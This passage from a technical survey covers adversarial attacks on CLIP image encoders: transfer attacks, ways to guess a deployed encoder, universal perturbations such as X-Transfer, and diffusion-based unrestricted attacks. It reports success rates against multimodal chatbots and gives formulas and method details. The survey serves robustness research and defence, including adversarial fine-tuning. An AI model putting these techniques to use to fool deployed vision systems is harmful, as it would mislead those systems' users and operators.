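where A adds up the sizes of the target's slopes for colour values on which the two models agree about the direction, and D does the same for those on which they disagree. If A makes up 60% of the total and D 40%, the perturbation has a fifth of the effect of a white-box attack, so the attacker needs five times the budget. If the split is 52% to 48%, they need 25 times the budget. Starting from the median of 0.2/255 for B/32, that would mean 1/255 in the first case and 5/255 in the second. These splits are only illustrations.

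Attackers have several ways to favour changes that both models agree on. **Momentum** adds each new gradient to a running total and takes the step from the total:

gᵗ⁺¹ = μ gᵗ + ∇L / ‖∇L‖₁

If μ is 1, all earlier gradients count as much as the newest one. Gradient components that keep changing sign as the image changes cancel out, and these are more likely to be specific to the surrogate than components that keep the same sign.

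The attacker can **randomly resize or shift the image** before each gradient calculation. The perturbation then has to work on many versions of the image, so it can't rely on exact pixel positions. This should help against vision transformers, which differ in where they cut the image into patches.

An attacker can use **several surrogates** by optimizing the perturbation on the sum of their losses. Changes that help on one surrogate but hurt on another mostly cancel out in the sum, so the attack favors changes that help on all of them, which are more likely to help on the target too.

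### Black-box results at 8/255

The RoZ benchmark tested both options on 1,000 ImageNet photos with a budget of 8/255. The table shows accuracy in percent for four of its models. The transferred images come from 12 steps of BIM, with and without momentum, and the query attacks also took 12 steps.

| Model under attack | Clean | Transferred, BIM | Transferred, momentum | NES | SPSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
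| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 63.4 | 62.8 | 61.1 | 41.0 | 40.5 |
| CLIP ResNet101 | 62.3 | 56.7 | 54.8 | 36.2 | 35.8 |
| Ordinary ViT-B/32 | 78.7 | 77.0 | 76.5 | 72.0 | 71.9 |
| Ordinary ResNet101 | 76.2 | 51.7 | 44.5 | 57.5 | 59.8 |

Wang and colleagues computed adversarial images on a ResNet-152, and these barely reduced the accuracy of CLIP's B/32. The non-CLIP B/32 lost just as little accuracy, while the non-CLIP ResNet101, which has nearly the same design as the ResNet-152, lost up to 32 points. The small drop for CLIP's B/32 therefore reflects how different it is from a ResNet-152, and doesn't show whether it would resist images computed on another CLIP encoder.

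Zhang and colleagues, who use CLIP to check altered images in *Foundation Model-Oriented Robustness*, also conclude that CLIP resists images made to fool other models. Their evidence is indirect, because they infer that CLIP still recognized FGSM images from the fact that starting their test with those images barely changed the scores.

More steps don't always help an attack transfer. A single FGSM step lowered the accuracy of CLIP's B/32 to 61.0%, slightly lower than 12 steps of BIM did, although BIM is far stronger when the attacker has the weights. The extra steps probably fit the perturbation more closely to the surrogate. Adding momentum to BIM made up for this on B/32 and lowered the ordinary ResNet101's accuracy by a further 7 points. Adding random resizing as well didn't help against either model.

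The query attacks, which don't depend on a surrogate, lowered the accuracy of CLIP's B/32 by about 22 points, compared with 7 for the ordinary B/32. When Wang and colleagues used NES to search for the smallest successful perturbation, the median was about 2/255 for CLIP and 23/255 for the ordinary model. CLIP's median was about ten times its white-box median. As with the white-box medians, part of the gap between the two models comes from CLIP misclassifying more unmodified images.

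CLIP isn't always the weaker model under query attacks. On CIFAR-10, NES reduced the accuracy of an ordinary ResNet50 with a linear classifier to 1.1% and that of CLIP's ResNet50 to 17.7%. A query attack with more steps or a better method could also lower the 41% accuracy that B/32 kept on ImageNet.

### Transfer between CLIP encoders

Inkawhich and colleagues tested attacks where the surrogate and the target are both CLIP models, a case RoZ leaves out. They used the label-free attack with 20 steps, momentum and random resizing, at a budget of 16/255. The table below shows zero-shot accuracy in percent on 100 ImageNet classes. Each row is a surrogate and each column a target, so cells where the two match show white-box attacks. "LAION" marks OpenCLIP models, and ConvNeXt is a convolutional network.

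| Surrogate | OpenAI B/32 | OpenAI B/16 | OpenAI L/14 | LAION B/32 | LAION L/14 | LAION H/14 | LAION ConvNeXt-XXL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 83.0 | 87.1 | 87.1 | 86.2 | 89.2 | 91.2 | 91.1 |
| OpenAI B/32 | 0.5 | 33.1 | 55.2 | 18.4 | 56.0 | 61.7 | 72.2 |
| OpenAI B/16 | 39.6 | 0.4 | 31.7 | 48.1 | 43.4 | 49.2 | 61.3 |
| OpenAI L/14 | 56.8 | 41.3 | 3.3 | 62.8 | 51.4 | 54.6 | 64.7 |
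| LAION B/32 | 7.2 | 24.3 | 46.8 | 0.2 | 39.6 | 46.8 | 66.2 |
| LAION L/14 | 35.1 | 20.4 | 19.6 | 36.0 | 1.4 | 18.6 | 45.6 |
| LAION H/14 | 34.1 | 19.2 | 15.2 | 35.9 | 13.2 | 1.3 | 37.3 |
| LAION B/32 and H/14 | 8.4 | 10.4 | 10.2 | – | 9.9 | – | 30.6 |
| The same two and DINOv2 | 8.2 | 7.7 | 6.9 | – | 6.8 | – | 18.2 |

Every surrogate lowered every target's accuracy by at least 18 percentage points. Attacks transferred especially well between the two B/32 encoders, even though these were trained on different datasets. Adversarial images made on LAION's B/32 reduced accuracy to 7.2% on OpenAI's B/32 but only to 39.6% on LAION's own L/14, so for these encoders, sharing a design mattered more than sharing training data.

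Similarity between models can't fully explain transfer, because transfer often works better in one direction than the other. Images made on LAION's L/14 reduced OpenAI's L/14 to 19.6% accuracy, while images made on OpenAI's L/14 left LAION's L/14 with 51.4%. OpenAI's L/14 was a poor surrogate in general, even against OpenAI's smaller encoders. LAION's H/14 had the best average result of any single surrogate. Inkawhich and colleagues suggest that its size may be the reason, but size alone can't explain the results, since OpenAI's L/14 is larger than OpenAI's B/16 and was a worse surrogate.

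The ConvNeXt was the hardest target for every surrogate. Combining B/32 and H/14 lowered its accuracy to 30.6%, and adding DINOv2 lowered it to 18.2%. DINOv2 learns from images without captions, so a surrogate trained with a different objective can help in an attack on CLIP. Combining surrogates doesn't always help, since LAION's B/32 did slightly better against OpenAI's B/32 alone than when combined with H/14. None of these comparisons includes SigLIP, whose loss is closer to CLIP's than DINOv2's is.

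Targeted attacks can transfer too. Inkawhich and colleagues started from random noise and used LAION's B/32 and H/14 models to make images meant to be classified as a chosen class. OpenAI's L/14 assigned the chosen class to 94% of them in a test with 20 ImageNet classes, and to 78% in a test with pet breeds. Starting from noise is probably easier than starting from a photo, which already matches another class.

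### Weak transfer at small budgets

A budget of 16/255 is at least eight times what an attacker with the weights needs. Fu, Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Proxy Robustness in Vision Language Models is Effortlessly Transferable*, tested transfer at 1/255. They used ten steps of PGD to make adversarial images on each of four versions of CLIP (B/32, B/16, ResNet50 and ResNet101), then classified them with the other three. B/32 lost no more than 20% of its performance on several of the eight test sets. ALIGN, a similar image-text model from Google, lost no more than 4 percentage points on any of seven test sets when it classified images made on CLIP.

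An ordinary CLIP model can correctly classify images that fool another, which Fu and colleagues call "proxy adversarial robustness". They use the first model's outputs to train the second to be more robust. Their result shows that simple attacks with small budgets transfer poorly between CLIP models with different designs. The first model may still be vulnerable to a white-box attack.

The perturbation budget alone may not explain the contrast with the table above, because the attacks also differed. Fu and colleagues also made adversarial images on B/32, at 4/255 and 8/255, and the other encoders kept at least 75% of their clean accuracy. Inkawhich and colleagues made theirs on OpenAI's B/32 at 16/255, and OpenAI's B/16 kept 38% of its clean accuracy on the 100 ImageNet classes and only 8% on Food101. Doubling the budget could have caused much of this difference.

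Fu and colleagues ran plain PGD on one surrogate at a time and did not mention momentum or random resizing. Their attack also seems to have been weak. When they ran ten steps of PGD at 1/255 directly on B/32, its average accuracy was still 17.4%. Two APGD attacks with the same budget lowered it to 1.7%, and Xing and colleagues reached 2.7% with ten steps of PGD. If the transferred images came from the same weak attack, many may not have fooled even the surrogate.

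The budget matters too. Inkawhich and colleagues attacked pet photos at several budgets, using B/32 and H/14 as surrogates. The attacks often needed about twice the budget to do as much damage to non-surrogate encoders as to H/14. In plots of the embeddings, attacked photos still lay among clean ones at 4/255. They separated completely at 8/255 on the surrogate, but only at 16/255 on OpenAI's L/14.

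These results are compatible if a transferred perturbation has only a fraction of its white-box effect, too little to change most answers at 1/255 but enough at 16/255. Neither study shows how a strong transfer attack would do at 1/255 or 2/255. A researcher could test this by attacking the same targets with several surrogates, momentum and random resizing at every budget from 1/255 to 16/255.

It is also uncertain whether weak transfer is special to CLIP. Fu and colleagues found strong transfer among small ordinary classifiers, where images made on a ResNet20 lowered the accuracy of six other networks from 84–93% to 6–15%. They say they can't explain the difference, but suspect that training an image encoder and a text encoder together lets models develop in more varied ways. In the RoZ results, however, the ordinary B/32 also resisted images made on a ResNet-152 at 8/255, although both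 had learned the same ImageNet classes. A large enough difference in design may therefore weaken transfer even without contrastive training.

### Guessing which encoder a system contains

An attacker may not need transfer if they can guess which model the system uses. Inkawhich and colleagues point out that few organisations can afford to train models of this size, and that most users download trained models from the same websites. In June 2023, a few models accounted for most downloads among the ten most popular zero-shot image classifiers on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. OpenAI and LAION were the main suppliers, and both mostly used standard vision transformers.

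An attacker who correctly guesses which encoder the target uses can download the weights and run a white-box attack, for which a perturbation of 1/255 is enough. An attacker who is unsure can use several popular encoders as surrogates. The target's own gradients help shape the perturbation if it is one of them, but the perturbation may transfer even if it isn't, particularly if the target has a similar design.

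Weak transfer at small budgets could help an attacker identify the encoder. The attacker could prepare a separate image for each popular model, each with a 1/255 perturbation, and upload them one by one. An image that fools the system would suggest that the system contains the model that image was made for. This would only work if the system doesn't resize or compress the images enough to destroy the perturbation.

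Inkawhich and colleagues assume that the system's owner hasn't fine-tuned the encoder, although attacks on a public encoder can also work against fine-tuned versions of it. The download figures are from 2023, and attackers now have more models to consider, including newer families such as SigLIP 2.

### CLIP as a surrogate for other classifiers

Attackers can also use CLIP to fool unrelated models. Most transfer attacks need a surrogate that recognizes the target's classes, usually one trained on the same data. CLIP can recognize any class the attacker can describe, so one copy could serve as the surrogate for many different classifiers.

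In *One Surrogate to Fool Them All*, Xu, Dai and colleagues (2025) tested an attack called UnivIntruder on 85 classifiers for four datasets, including ImageNet and CIFAR-10. The attack uses OpenCLIP's B/32 as its only surrogate. The attacker needs the names of the target's classes and some public images, but not the target's training data or any queries to it. The attack produces a single pattern δ that should make the target assign the chosen class to any image.

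Instead of comparing the image directly with class prompts, UnivIntruder compares how the image embedding moves with the difference between two text embeddings:

scoreₖ = cos( φ(x + δ) − φ(x), ψ(tₖ) − ψ(t₀) )

Here t₀ describes what the original image shows, and tₖ describes class k. If the public images all have a slight blue tint, for example, the tint affects both image embeddings and mostly disappears in the subtraction. The pattern then doesn't have to compensate for it, and should work better on images without a tint. The attack raises the score of the chosen class relative to the others. It also randomly rotates, shifts, scales and flips the images and covers parts of them, so that the pattern doesn't depend too much on one surrogate.

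The table compares UnivIntruder with three earlier targeted attacks on ImageNet classifiers, at UnivIntruder's default budget of 32/255. It shows the percentage of images classified as the attacker's chosen class, averaged over seven families of networks.

| Attack | Surrogate: ResNet50 trained on ImageNet | Surrogate: CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Logit Margin | 40.6 | 9.4 |
| FFT | 65.3 | 11.2 |
| CGNC | 66.9 | 28.2 |
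| UnivIntruder | – | 69.7 |

The earlier attacks worked far worse with CLIP as the surrogate than with an ImageNet model, so CLIP isn't a good surrogate for every method. The RoZ test was roughly the reverse, and its images, made on an ImageNet model, rarely fooled CLIP. The two aren't directly comparable, because RoZ counted any wrong class as a success. UnivIntruder's own results ranged from 85.1% for the MobileNet family to 40.8% for Swin, a type of transformer.

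These perturbations are much larger than those that defeat CLIP with white-box access. On CIFAR-10, UnivIntruder's success rate fell from 96.3% at 32/255 to 71.1% at 16/255. Of ten volunteers who knew about adversarial images, most could see the perturbations at 32/255, but at 16/255 the volunteers judged them invisible in 64.5% of cases.

Xu and colleagues also tested the attack on commercial services at 16/255, submitting 100 altered photos to each by hand. They report success rates of up to 84% on image search engines and up to 80% on the chatbots GPT-4 and Claude 3.5. An attacker who can send some queries may combine UnivIntruder with an existing query attack. In tests on other classifiers, this reduced the number of queries needed by nearly 80%.

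## Can one fixed perturbation fool CLIP on most images?

Most of the attacks described above compute a new perturbation for every image. A universal perturbation is one fixed pattern that an attacker computes once and then adds to any image. UnivIntruder uses such a pattern against ordinary classifiers, with CLIP as the surrogate. Whether a universal perturbation can fool CLIP itself on most images depends on the perturbation budget. At 12/255, the strongest published pattern cuts the accuracy of CLIP encoders that the attacker never had access to by more than half. Attacks made for a single image need only 1/255 or 2/255 to bring accuracy close to zero, and none of the studies below shows a universal pattern working at budgets that small.

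### Two objectives

An untargeted universal attack looks for a pattern δ that moves the embeddings of many images away from where they started:

minimise the average over images x of cos( φ(x + δ), φ(x) ), subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

This is the label-free objective averaged over a large collection of images, so the attacker doesn't need class prompts or labels. A targeted universal attack chooses a text t and moves every image toward it:

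maximise the average over images x of cos( φ(x + δ), ψ(t) ), subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

The attacker can use PGD for both objectives. At each step they add the current pattern to a batch of images, average the gradients over the batch and update the pattern instead of the images. In *X-Transfer Attacks*, Huang, Erfani and colleagues use batches of 1,024 ImageNet photos and go through the dataset once, with steps of 0.5/255. Once the pattern is finished, the attacker only has to add it to an image.

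### Why one pattern works on unrelated images

A fixed pattern works only if the same changes tend to lower the correct class's score on many images. If each image's slopes were unrelated to those of the others, the pattern would do no more harm than random noise. The overlap can be slight because the budget is large. As with transferred perturbations, the effective budget is ε · (A − D), where A is now the share of an image's total slope that the pattern uses against the correct class, and D is the share that works in that class's favour.

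The median image needs a change of about 0.2/255 to fool B/32. With ε = 12/255, a split of 51% to 49% is enough, since 12 × 0.02 = 0.24. With ε = 1/255, the split would have to be 60% to 40%. A random pattern of ±12/255 typically has an effect of only 0.03/255, so the universal pattern has to do slightly better than chance. These estimates are rough because slopes change over a distance as long as 12/255.

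The patterns suggest what the images have in common. Untargeted perturbations for ordinary classifiers usually look meaningless to people, but those that Huang and colleagues computed on CLIP encoders often look like buildings mixed with nonsense lettering. As the number of surrogates grew, the shapes became clearer and the success rate rose.

These shapes seem to come from what the encoders learned, not from the photos used to compute the pattern. With four CLIP encoders fine-tuned on satellite and aerial images, the pattern looked like an aerial image whether the team computed it with ordinary photos or aerial ones. The team suspects that buildings appear in the other patterns because of the web images used to train most CLIP encoders, but nobody has analysed those collections closely enough to check.

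But CLIP doesn't classify the altered images as buildings. The table shows which class OpenAI's L/14 chose most often after the team added an X-Transfer pattern to every image in a test set.

| Test set | Classes | Most common answer | Share of images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | Ray (the fish) | 99.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | Ship | 87.6% |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 43 | Ice warning | 76.0% |
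| SUN397 (scenes) | 397 | Cheese factory | 30.7% |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | Jay | 18.0% |
| Food101 | 101 | Cheese plate | 16.7% |
| Stanford Cars | 196 | Bentley Arnage | 9.8% |

The untargeted objective only moves embeddings away from their starting points, but many of them end up close together. On CIFAR-100, almost every perturbed image has the same nearest prompt. The perturbation therefore acts like an object that CLIP recognizes in every image, and it can outweigh the rest of the image. On ImageNet the predictions are more varied, but CLIP still assigns 18% of the images to a single class, compared with 0.1% if its predictions were spread evenly.

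The pattern has the strongest effect on CIFAR images, perhaps because they are blurry once enlarged, so most of the fine detail the encoder receives comes from the pattern.

### AdvCLIP: one patch for every task

In *AdvCLIP*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2023) assumed that the attacker can download the victim's CLIP encoder but doesn't know what the victim uses it for. They call this setting "quasi-black-box", though the attack is white-box with respect to the encoder.

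AdvCLIP pastes a patch covering 3% of the image into the bottom right corner, instead of making small changes to the whole image. It trains a generator network to produce the patch from fixed random noise. The training loss pushes each patched image's embedding away from the embeddings of the original image and its caption. It also changes which images are neighbours in the embedding space, so that patched images end up far from their original class and still cause errors if the victim trains a new classifier.

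The team tested this on classifiers trained on top of five frozen CLIP encoders. Patches made with the NUS-WIDE image collection lowered accuracy by an average of 60 percentage points across eight test sets. The result seems sensitive to the setup. On NUS-WIDE itself, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues report a drop of 73 points for B/16. *Sample-agnostic Adversarial Perturbation for Vision-Language Pre-training Models*, a 2024 paper with a competing patch, reports a drop of 28 points for AdvCLIP and 66 for its own method.

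AdvCLIP's patches don't carry over to other encoders. When Huang and colleagues tried them on nine CLIP encoders, zero-shot accuracy fell by about 3% on average.

### ETU and C-PGC: attacking unseen encoders

Zhang, Huang and Bai (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Perturbations for Vision-Language Pre-trained Models*, designed ETU to find a single perturbation that also works on encoders the attacker can't download. ETU computes the perturbation on one surrogate model and can change every pixel value by up to 12/255. Its loss moves the altered image away from both the original image and its caption.

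To keep the pattern from working only on the surrogate, ETU also cuts random regions out of the pattern, enlarges them to full size and requires each to work alone. It tests these enlarged regions on mixed images too, each made by blending two crops of one photo and then adding a faint copy of another.

The next table shows how often, as a percentage, a pattern computed on OpenAI's B/16 stopped CLIP from ranking a correct caption first. The simple version leaves out the enlarged regions and mixed images.

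| Encoder under attack | Simple version, Flickr30K | ETU, Flickr30K | ETU, MSCOCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 (the surrogate) | 92.0 | 88.5 | 93.6 |
| ResNet50 | 42.5 | 56.8 | 78.6 |
| ResNet101 | 35.9 | 52.5 | 72.0 |
| ViT-B/32 | 21.8 | 22.6 | 45.1 |
| ViT-L/14 | 20.6 | 20.9 | 43.5 |

ETU's additions help against the two ResNets but make almost no difference against B/32 and L/14. The team computed and tested the pattern on the same Flickr30K images, so only the MSCOCO column shows how well it works on new images. The attack succeeds more often there, probably because MSCOCO has more candidate captions and a smaller shift is enough to change which one ranks first.

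A month later, Fang, Kong and colleagues (2024) proposed C-PGC in *One Perturbation is Enough*. It trains a generator network to produce the perturbation using a contrastive loss, the type of loss used to train CLIP. Here, the loss treats an image's true captions as wrong answers and the captions furthest from it in a random batch as right ones. Another term moves the altered image away from the original.

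When the surrogate was a vision transformer CLIP, C-PGC's success rate against a convolutional CLIP on Flickr30K was 66.1%, compared with 57.5% for ETU. When the surrogate was ALBEF, a different kind of image-text model, C-PGC's success rate against the vision transformer CLIP was 43.1%, compared with 23.8% for ETU. But C-PGC also replaced one word in each text, while ETU changed only the image, so these results don't show which method makes the better image pattern. When Huang and colleagues compared the image patterns alone on zero-shot classification, the best versions of the two methods performed almost equally well.

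The reversed contrastive loss also matters less against CLIP than against other models. When Fang and colleagues removed it from the attack computed on ALBEF, the success rate fell from 62.1% to 35.0% against TCL, a model similar to ALBEF, but stayed at 43% against the vision transformer version of CLIP.

### X-Transfer: choosing from a pool of surrogates

ETU and C-PGC each use one surrogate at a time. Adding surrogates often helps image-specific attacks, but computing gradients through dozens of large encoders at every step is slow. X-Transfer, which appeared in May 2025, keeps a pool of encoders and uses only some of them at each step. Its three versions use 4 of 16 encoders, 8 of 32, and 16 of 64.

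The attack treats this choice as a bandit problem, named after a gambler who has to decide which slot machines to play without knowing how well each one pays. For every encoder i it keeps a running average Rᵢ of the loss Lᵢ, which is the average cosine between clean and altered embeddings:

Rᵢ ← (1 − m) Rᵢ + m Lᵢ

Here m sets how much weight the newest value gets. A high Rᵢ means that the pattern isn't fooling encoder i yet. Each encoder then gets an upper-confidence-bound score:

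scoreᵢ = Rᵢ + √( 2 ln n / nᵢ )

where nᵢ is how often the attack has picked encoder i and n is the total number of picks. The second term is a bonus for encoders that the attack has rarely tried, since their running averages may be out of date. Suppose there have been 2,000 picks. An encoder with an average cosine of 0.8 and 200 picks scores 0.80 + 0.28 = 1.08. One with a cosine of 0.5 and only 50 picks scores 0.50 + 0.55 = 1.05. The encoder that is harder to fool comes out slightly ahead.

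The attack picks the k encoders with the highest scores and updates the pattern using their average loss:

δ ← Π( δ − η · sign( ∇ (1/k) Σᵢ Lᵢ ) )

This is a PGD step that lowers the cosines, with a step size η of 0.5/255 and a budget of 12/255.

### Zero-shot results

Huang and colleagues tested the patterns on nine encoders outside the pool. Five were OpenAI's (ResNet50, ResNet101, B/32, B/16 and L/14). The others were a SigLIP B/16, MetaCLIP's bigG/14, and two large encoders from the EVA and CLIPA families, which use modified training recipes.

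The table shows each pattern's success rate, the percentage of clean accuracy it removes, averaged over the nine encoders. For ETU and C-PGC, it shows the best version of each, both computed on OpenAI's B/16.

| Test set | ETU | C-PGC | X-Transfer loss, one encoder | Pool of 16 | Pool of 32 | Pool of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 70.2 | 63.7 | 72.7 | 86.6 | 86.9 | 87.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 86.5 | 82.9 | 88.3 | 97.5 | 97.6 | 97.8 |
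| Food101 | 47.1 | 51.3 | 49.9 | 74.8 | 78.7 | 80.1 |
| GTSRB | 71.1 | 70.2 | 72.3 | 89.3 | 88.6 | 89.4 |
| ImageNet | 34.1 | 40.4 | 31.2 | 56.0 | 62.8 | 63.4 |
| Stanford Cars | 31.1 | 38.1 | 26.3 | 52.1 | 60.0 | 64.6 |
| STL-10 | 27.5 | 28.2 | 19.2 | 46.8 | 50.4 | 57.1 |
| SUN397 | 31.0 | 37.9 | 27.6 | 50.7 | 64.1 | 65.0 |
| Average | 49.8 | 51.6 | 48.4 | 69.2 | 73.6 | 75.6 |

With the largest pool, an encoder with 75% clean accuracy on ImageNet would typically keep about 27%. X-Transfer also outperformed every earlier method on each of the nine encoders.

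X-Transfer has little room to improve on CIFAR-10, where its success rate averages 87.6%. If an attack made a CLIP model with 90% clean accuracy label every image a ship, the model would still be right about the ships, which are a tenth of the test set, and the attack's success rate would be 89%.

Before X-Transfer, methods designed for CLIP had little advantage over Meta-UAP, which was computed on three ordinary ImageNet classifiers. Meta-UAP had an average success rate of 50.8%, about the same as ETU and C-PGC. In the RoZ benchmark, images made to fool one ordinary classifier at 8/255 barely affected CLIP's B/32, so a universal pattern with a larger budget may transfer better than an image-specific one.

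None of the nine target encoders were in the attacker's pool of 64 models, but many were closely related to models that were. The pool contains a SigLIP model trained on the same data as the SigLIP target, smaller MetaCLIP and CLIPA models, and a slightly modified version of the EVA target. These results therefore apply to an attacker who doesn't have the exact weights but can download similar models.

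### What the pool contributes

Going from one encoder to a pool of 16 raises the average success rate by 21 points. Doubling the pool adds 4 points, and doubling it again adds 2. The larger pools also contain larger encoders, and the attack uses more of them at each step, so these gains don't come from the number of encoders alone.

Having a pool of encoders matters more than the rule for selecting from it. With 16 encoders, picking four at random at each step gave 66.9%, compared with 69.2% for the upper-confidence-bound rule and 69.0% for a simpler rule that picks at random half the time and otherwise takes the encoders that are hardest to fool. Random picks thus provide 18 of the 21 percentage points gained over a single encoder.

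Picking one of the 16 encoders at each step worked about as well as using all of them, and took 0.3 GPU-days instead of 8.

The choice of loss makes a large difference. When Huang and colleagues used ETU's loss in X-Transfer with the pool of 16, the success rate was 48.2%, no higher than ETU's with one surrogate. Using MSCOCO photos instead of ImageNet to compute the pattern lowered X-Transfer's success rate only from 69.2% to 65.4%.

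The rule picked vision transformers most often. Patterns computed on vision transformers also worked against ResNets, but patterns computed on ResNets did poorly against vision transformers. The same difference appears in the older methods. C-PGC's average success rate was 52% when computed on B/16 and 24% when computed on ResNet101.

### Turning every image into the same thing

For the targeted version, the team chose ten texts, such as "A great white shark flying over a bridge". For each text, they computed patterns, added the text to each test set's list of classes, and counted how often the nine encoders ranked it first.

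With the pool of 64, the encoders matched an average of 80.4% of images to the attacker's text. The rate was above 92% on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, GTSRB and STL-10, and between 54% and 61% on ImageNet, SUN397 and Stanford Cars. The average with the pool of 16 was 75.8%.

Targeted attacks are normally harder than untargeted ones, but on STL-10 the targeted patterns succeeded on 92.7% of images, while the untargeted ones removed only 57.1% of the accuracy. The label-free attack on single images also did worst on STL-10, probably because it doesn't aim at any of the few wrong classes. The targeted pattern, in contrast, moves the embedding toward a prompt that the team added to the list.

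The targeted patterns were weaker in image search. In searches of about 3,900 MSCOCO images for the attacker's text, an altered image ranked 168th on average. That is in the top 5%, but it wouldn't be on the first page of results.

The patterns also affect chatbots that contain a CLIP encoder. LLaVA described an image of a city at night, with the shark pattern added, as "A shark is flying over a city". The untargeted pattern from the pool of 64 lowered LLaVA's caption score on MSCOCO by 30%, a much smaller loss than in zero-shot classification.

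### Universal attacks since X-Transfer

Newer work mostly targets chatbots. *LAMP* (2026) designs universal perturbations for models that take several images at once. Against a version of the chatbot Mantis that uses CLIP, it reports success rates of 72.6% on captions and 73.4% on questions about images, compared with 23.2% and 29.5% for X-Transfer. These results don't show that LAMP would also outperform X-Transfer on zero-shot classification. *Universal Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Target-View Routed Meta Optimization* (2026) targets chatbots whose weights are secret.

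*Revealing Physical-World Semantic Vulnerabilities* (2026) also shows a large drop in success when universal patches for infrared images are computed on a single CLIP-style surrogate encoder and tested on others. Patches computed on OpenAI's L/14 succeeded on 94–100% of images with that encoder, but their average success rate across the attacked encoders was 31–51%, depending on the images used to compute the patch.

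### Smaller budgets and more robust encoders

ETU, C-PGC and X-Transfer all use 12/255 in their main tests. *Exploiting Vision Encoder Vulnerabilities for Universal Adversarial Perturbations on Large Vision-Language Models* (2024) uses 16/255 and disturbs the middle layers of CLIP's encoder instead of its final output.

Fang and colleagues tested C-PGC at several perturbation budgets, with ALBEF as the surrogate. At 4/255 the attack was "severely compromised" because, they say, a pattern that faint can't carry enough information to work on many different images. Success rose with the budget, but more slowly between 12/255 and 16/255. Zhang, Huang and Bai also found that ETU worked better with larger budgets.

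Huang and colleagues didn't test X-Transfer below 12/255. A pattern computed with access to the victim model's weights might do better at small budgets than one meant for unseen encoders, but none of these studies reports CLIP's zero-shot accuracy under such a pattern at 1/255 or 2/255. Researchers could measure this by running the untargeted objective on B/32 alone at each budget from 1/255 to 12/255.

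Adversarial fine-tuning largely stops these patterns. X-Transfer tested two CLIP encoders that other researchers had fine-tuned on images attacked at 2/255, one with the method of Schlarmann and colleagues and one with that of Mao and colleagues. The universal pattern removed 13.4% of the first encoder's accuracy and 6.6% of the second's, averaged over the eight test sets. The losses were largest on traffic signs, at 33.0% and 17.9%, and were 5.9% and 3.0% on ImageNet.

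Encoders trained to resist changes of 2/255 can withstand a fixed pattern six times as large because, on any given image, many of the pattern's changes do nothing or even help the correct class. An attack computed for each image at 12/255 would be a far harder test.

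## What changes when the attacker is not held to small pixel changes?

Shifting a photo one pixel to the left can turn black pixels white at sharp edges. The ℓ∞ measure counts this as the largest possible change, 255/255, yet nobody would notice it. A pattern of 12/255 counts as a much smaller change but may show clearly against a blue sky. *Efficient Generation of Targeted and Transferable Adversarial Examples for Vision-Language Models* (Guo, Pang et al., 2024) attributes the growing interest in attacks that don't limit the size of pixel changes to this mismatch between ℓ∞ distance and human perception.

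Without a budget, some other rule has to define a valid attack. Kuurila-Zhang, Chen and Zhao (2025), in *VENOM*, require that the image looks natural and that the model disagrees with a person about what it shows. If f(x) is the model's answer and o(x) is the person's, an unrestricted adversarial example is any natural-looking image x with

f(x) ≠ o(x)

Every ordinary misclassification meets this definition. OpenAI's L/14 misclassifies about a quarter of ImageNet photos, so an attacker could pick one of those without computing anything. Collins, French and colleagues (2025) call misclassified real photos "natural adversarial samples" in *NatADiff*. An attack adds control by letting the attacker choose which object is misclassified and sometimes which wrong answer the model gives.

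Finding o(x) requires human judgment, so many studies rely on automatic measures of image quality. SSIM compares the local structure of two images, and LPIPS compares the activations they produce in a neural network. FID compares the statistics of a set of generated images with those of real ones, with lower values meaning a closer match. Images can score well on all three even if their objects are no longer recognizable.

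### Attacking with a diffusion model

A diffusion model is a network that makes images by removing noise. For training, one takes a real image x₀ and mixes it with random noise η:

xₜ = √ᾱₜ · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱₜ) · η

The factor ᾱₜ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as t grows, so xₜ goes from an almost clean image to almost pure noise. The network learns to predict the noise in xₜ. To make a new image, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little of the predicted noise at each step, usually guided by a text prompt. Stable Diffusion does this on a compressed version of the image called a latent code, which a decoder D turns into pixels. For an image of 224 by 224 pixels, the code has 3,136 numbers, 1/48 as many as the image has colour values.

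One kind of attack starts from a given photo x and **optimizes its latent code** z:

maximise L(D(z), y) − λ · distance(D(z), x)

Here L is the loss for the true class y, as in PGD, and λ sets how closely the result must follow the photo. The decoder has learned to produce plausible images, so changes to the code tend to appear as altered shapes and shading instead of pixel noise. *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) works this way and uses a soft pixel limit as its distance. Its changes are mostly smooth and spread over large areas. DiffAttack, an older method, also keeps the result close to the photo but changes the code partway through denoising.

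The other kind **steers the denoising steps**. At each step, the attacker adds the gradient of a CLIP score to the direction in which the diffusion model would move anyway:

direction = −(predicted noise) / √(1 − ᾱₜ) + s · ∇cos( φ(xₜ), φ(x_target) )

The first term makes the image more natural, the second moves its CLIP embedding toward that of a target image, and s sets the balance. AdvDiffVLM, the attack by Guo and colleagues, uses this approach. Their printed formula subtracts the gradient, which would lower the similarity, so the sign is probably an error. AdvDiffVLM adds noise to a real photo for only the first fifth of the noise schedule, so that much of the photo survives, and then denoises it.

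To attack a zero-shot classifier, the attacker could replace the cosine with the log-probability of a wrong class. With a large s, however, the diffusion model may draw an object of that class, which CLIP would then classify correctly. Another method, AdvDiff, prompts the diffusion model with the true class while using the classifier's gradient to steer the image toward the wrong one. Collins and colleagues warn that this often produces a normal picture with a small hidden perturbation, much like one from PGD. Their own method, NatADiff, weakens such perturbations by averaging the classifier's output over several transformed copies of the image. It also steers toward a prompt that names both classes, so that the picture takes on visible features of the wrong one.

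### Tests on chatbots and ordinary classifiers

AdvDiffVLM uses four CLIP encoders as surrogates, but it attacks systems that describe images. Guo and colleagues count an attack as successful if the description mentions the main object of the target text. The attack succeeded on 91.2% of images with LLaVA, 66.7% with BLIP-2, 58.6% with MiniGPT-4 and 100% with UniDiffuser, which contains one of the four surrogates.

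Removing the limit on pixel changes raised success rates only modestly on some targets. The strongest conventional attack in the comparison, limited to 16/255, reached 89.5% on LLaVA and 47.8% on MiniGPT-4. On GPT-4V the two attacks reached 35% and 37%, a difference that could easily be due to chance in a test of 100 images. The unrestricted attack had a clearer advantage in speed, taking 139 seconds per image instead of 732.

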